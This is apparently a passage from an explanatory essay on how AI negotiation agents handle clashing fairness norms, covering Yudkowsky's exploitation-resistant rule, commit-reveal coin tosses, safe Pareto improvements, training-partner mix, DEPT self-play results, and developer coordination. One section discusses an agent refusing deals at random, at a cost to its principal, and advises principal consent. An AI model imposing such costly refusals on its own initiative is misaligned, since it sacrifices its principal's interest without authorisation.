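This works less well in the van example, where a reasonable rule supports each timetable. A bakery that wants more money can appeal to total benefit, and a café can appeal to equal gains. An agent that deals with the same counterpart repeatedly could check whether it keeps to one rule. A firm that argued for total benefit last month and equal shares this month, each time to its own advantage, probably doesn't believe in either rule.

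Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose you consider (12, 12) fair, your counterpart considers (11, 13) fair, and failing to agree gives both sides 8. If you accept (11, 13), counterparts have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. If you accept only (10, 11), the counterpart gets less than the 12 it would get under your fair split, but both sides still do better than with no deal.

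When only two deals exist, an agent can get a similar effect by refusing at random. The forum discussion *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes rejecting unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose one deal gives an insister 4 and the agent 2, and the other gives the reverse. If the agent considers 3 each fair, it should accept the insister's demand for 4 less than 75% of the time. At 70%, the insister averages 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the agent averages 1.4.

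The agent's principal may not like this policy. Always yielding would earn 2 from the same insister, so the policy earns the principal 0.6 less per such meeting on average. The refusals are worthwhile only if they change what counterparts do, so counterparts must know about the policy or meet the agent often. Other firms also benefit from the deterrent without bearing the loss. In a single sale with a stranger, yielding is usually better for the principal, and a developer shouldn't add random refusals without the principal's consent.

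Yudkowsky's rule also assumes that the agent knows what is fair. One reply to the post suggests that each side should get the share that the other considers fair for it. In the example, this gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But a party would then lose nothing by exaggerating its own fair share, so even slight spite could lead it to do so. A counterpart may also have other partners. A customer who gets a smaller order at an unfairly low price can place the same order with another seller and so avoid any penalty.

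A third approach is to agree on a tie-breaking rule before the talks. The agents could toss a coin, or take turns if they negotiate regularly. To prevent cheating in the coin toss, each agent can choose a secret number and send the other a coded version that commits it to that number. Both then reveal their numbers, and an even sum selects one deal and an odd sum the other. The result must be binding, because otherwise the loser would have a reason to reopen the talks.

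Letting the models find a tie-breaker by themselves would be risky. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then picked an option by its position, such as the first in a randomly ordered list. Two agents with differently ordered lists would choose different deals. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans improved coordination, but commercial contracts rarely have such an option.

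### Making a clash less costly

The agents could also agree to make the outcome less harmful when their demands clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to bargaining strategies that leave all parties better off whatever their original strategies were, without requiring them to agree on what is fair. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. If all agents adopt these strategies, each gets at least as much as in the deal it likes least.

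A developer has to check that the softer result doesn't encourage more clashes. If two insisters get 1 each instead of 0, everyone is at least as well off as before, provided the number of insisters stays the same. But an insister's average is now 4 − 3x, where x is the share of agents who insist, so agents do better by insisting until half of them do it. Everyone then averages 2.5 instead of 2.67. The proposals aim to avoid shifting bargaining power, so an agent should adopt a softer fallback only if its counterparts can't gain by demanding more.

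### Choosing training partners

The same arithmetic applies to training, where the mix of partners can matter as much as the reward. If only 10% of an agent's training partners insist and the rest always yield, the agent earns 3.6 by insisting and 2.9 by being flexible, so reinforcement learning will tend to produce an agent that insists. If half of the partners insist, it will tend to produce one that yields.

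A useful set of partners would include scripts that follow different fairness rules, models from other companies, and agents from separate training runs. Some partners should be stubborn and others should yield only up to a point, since an agent trained with partners that always give in learns to demand more. In population training, a developer trains several agents at once and keeps changing the pairings. This exposes each agent to partners that are also learning, but the agents may all converge on one norm, so the training should still include a few outside partners.

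The developer should vary the parties' preferences too. If the bakery always gains more from the early timetable, an agent may learn to propose that timetable instead of learning a general rule. Changing the values and swapping the sides makes it learn which deal follows from each rule. Swapping sides also shows whether the agent applies a rule consistently or only when the rule benefits its own principal.

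Published training runs have so far used a fairly narrow range of partners. Bergemann and colleagues list training against a single opponent as a limitation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller trained against one fixed buyer and tested against three, with a wider range of budgets. All three buyers were snapshots from the same training run, so they may well have applied the same standard for a fair price.

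*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a stronger test, in which a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters negotiated with GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced in training. Training raised the buyer's deal rate from 60.5% to 75.0% and its reward from −0.274 to 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. The trained buyer's skill carried over to a new opponent. But a buyer can win a good price without being able to recognise another party's idea of fairness, and 25% of talks still ended without a deal.

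Training may not be enough on its own. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that rewards can't reliably make agents comply with norms, so a separate mechanism should enforce constraints while the agent is running. This makes sense for constraints that software can check, such as whether a proposed split is on an approved list. Software can't as easily judge whether a counterpart's appeal to fairness is sincere, and varied training could help with that.

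### A stalemate in the learning

When a model trains only against itself, it can stop improving. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in three language games. In Negotiation, two players trade five goods that they value differently. In Two Dollar, they divide a sum of money under secret instructions. In Don't Say It, each tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

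The impasse in the title refers to stalled learning, not stalled talks. If every practice game ends the same way, every advantage falls to zero and the model learns nothing, as with the eight equally scored attempts at the house sale. In ordinary self-play on Negotiation, the training reward and the length of the games rose as usual, but the win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell, which a developer who looked only at the training reward would have missed.

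The researchers' method, Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training (DEPT), keeps two running averages of each side's results. The fast one moves halfway towards each new result, and the slow one moves 5% of the way. The software also calculates H, which is 0 if all games in a batch end the same way and 1 if wins, losses and draws are equally common. The strength of the intervention is

λ = (1 − tanh|fast − slow|) × √(1 − H)

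It is close to 1 when the averages have stopped moving apart and nearly all games end the same way. The software then compares the most common result with the highest value the fast average has reached, and rarer results with the lowest. This makes common results look worse and rare ones better, which pushes the model to try something new.

Suppose every game in a batch is a draw and both averages are 0. Ordinary training would not change the model. With DEPT, λ is 1, and if the fast average once reached 0.875, each draw gets an advantage of −0.875 and the model becomes less likely to repeat the moves that led to the draw. Three wins in a row are enough to raise the fast average from 0 to 0.875, so this reference value may reflect luck more than skill.

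Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models. The table gives the average win rates in Negotiation.

| Model and test | Best other training method | DEPT |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard game | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| 8B, standard game | 17.3% | 31.9% |
| 4B, random values and fewer turns | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| 8B, random values and fewer turns | 13.0% | 17.1% |

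DEPT clearly helped in the standard game, where the ranking of the goods' values was fixed. When the values changed from game to game and the players had six turns instead of ten, its win rates roughly halved, and most of the 4B model's lead disappeared. The models had probably learned the usual values to some extent, although the shorter games may also have lowered their win rates. This is another reason to vary preferences during training.

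The results do not show whether DEPT prevents deadlock, because the win rate does not separate draws from losses, and a draw can mean either that the game ran out of turns or that the payoffs were equal. The scoring would also suit few principals, because a player wins only by ending up with more than the other. If both players start with goods worth 100 and a trade leaves them with 106 and 107, the first player loses despite gaining 6. DEPT's method for keeping practice games varied may still be useful with a reward based on the principal's own surplus.

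### Should developers agree on norms?

Better training by one developer can't guarantee that its agents will cooperate with other developers' agents. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that separately developed systems are more likely to clash because each performs well mainly with partners like those it trained with. People seem to have a similar problem. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum and another can refuse, average offers were typically 42% to 48% among Western students but ranged from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies.

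More capable agents may still disagree about which rule is fair. They could discuss which rule to use, but each rule favours one side, so choosing one is another bargaining problem. Torges concedes that reasonable agents might settle it through discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

Torges expects developers to find agreement easier because they don't yet know who will benefit from which rule. Suppose two developers each expect their agents to represent bakeries and cafés equally often. The early timetable would earn their customers $250 on average and the late one $200, so both developers should prefer the rule that gives the greatest total benefit. But if 90% of one developer's customers are bakeries and 90% of the other's are cafés, the early timetable would earn the first group $370 on average and the second $130, and the developers would have the same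 dispute as their agents.

Once developers have agreed on a norm, they should mostly keep to it without outside enforcement, since an agent that departs from it alone risks losing deals. The agreement could cover a welfare function, a procedure for resolving disputes, or common training conditions. A weaker measure would be a pre-release tournament in which different companies' agents negotiate with each other, so that each developer can find and fix clashes.

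There are also good reasons for caution. Developers in a close race may commit to incompatible rules before they see what the others have chosen. Developers that release new versions regularly may hold out for the rule that suits them, hoping others will adapt. A requirement to test new agents against existing ones would favour whoever releases first, which might speed up the race.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, though Torges leaves open what limits it would place on such agreements. If competing firms agree on how their agents divide the gains from trade, they may in effect be agreeing on prices. A common rule could also hurt some principals even if it benefits most. For example, a café owner who is never on the bakery's side of the deal may not want an agent that accepts $100 simply because bakeries gain more.

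Torges is mainly concerned with catastrophic conflict between very powerful AI systems, where the harm from a single failure could outweigh these drawbacks. Missed commercial deals are less serious, so the case for a binding common norm is weaker. For ordinary trade, developers may only need to share a standard way for agents to state which fairness rules they accept, and a coin toss for when two rules conflict. Each principal could still choose its own limit and reject rules it finds unfair.

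Developers would also need to test whether agents use such a procedure. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes planned tests for behaviour that would block mutually beneficial changes in how agents bargain. A simple commercial version would pair two agents with different fairness rules, offer them a binding coin toss, and record whether both accept it and whether the loser keeps to the result.
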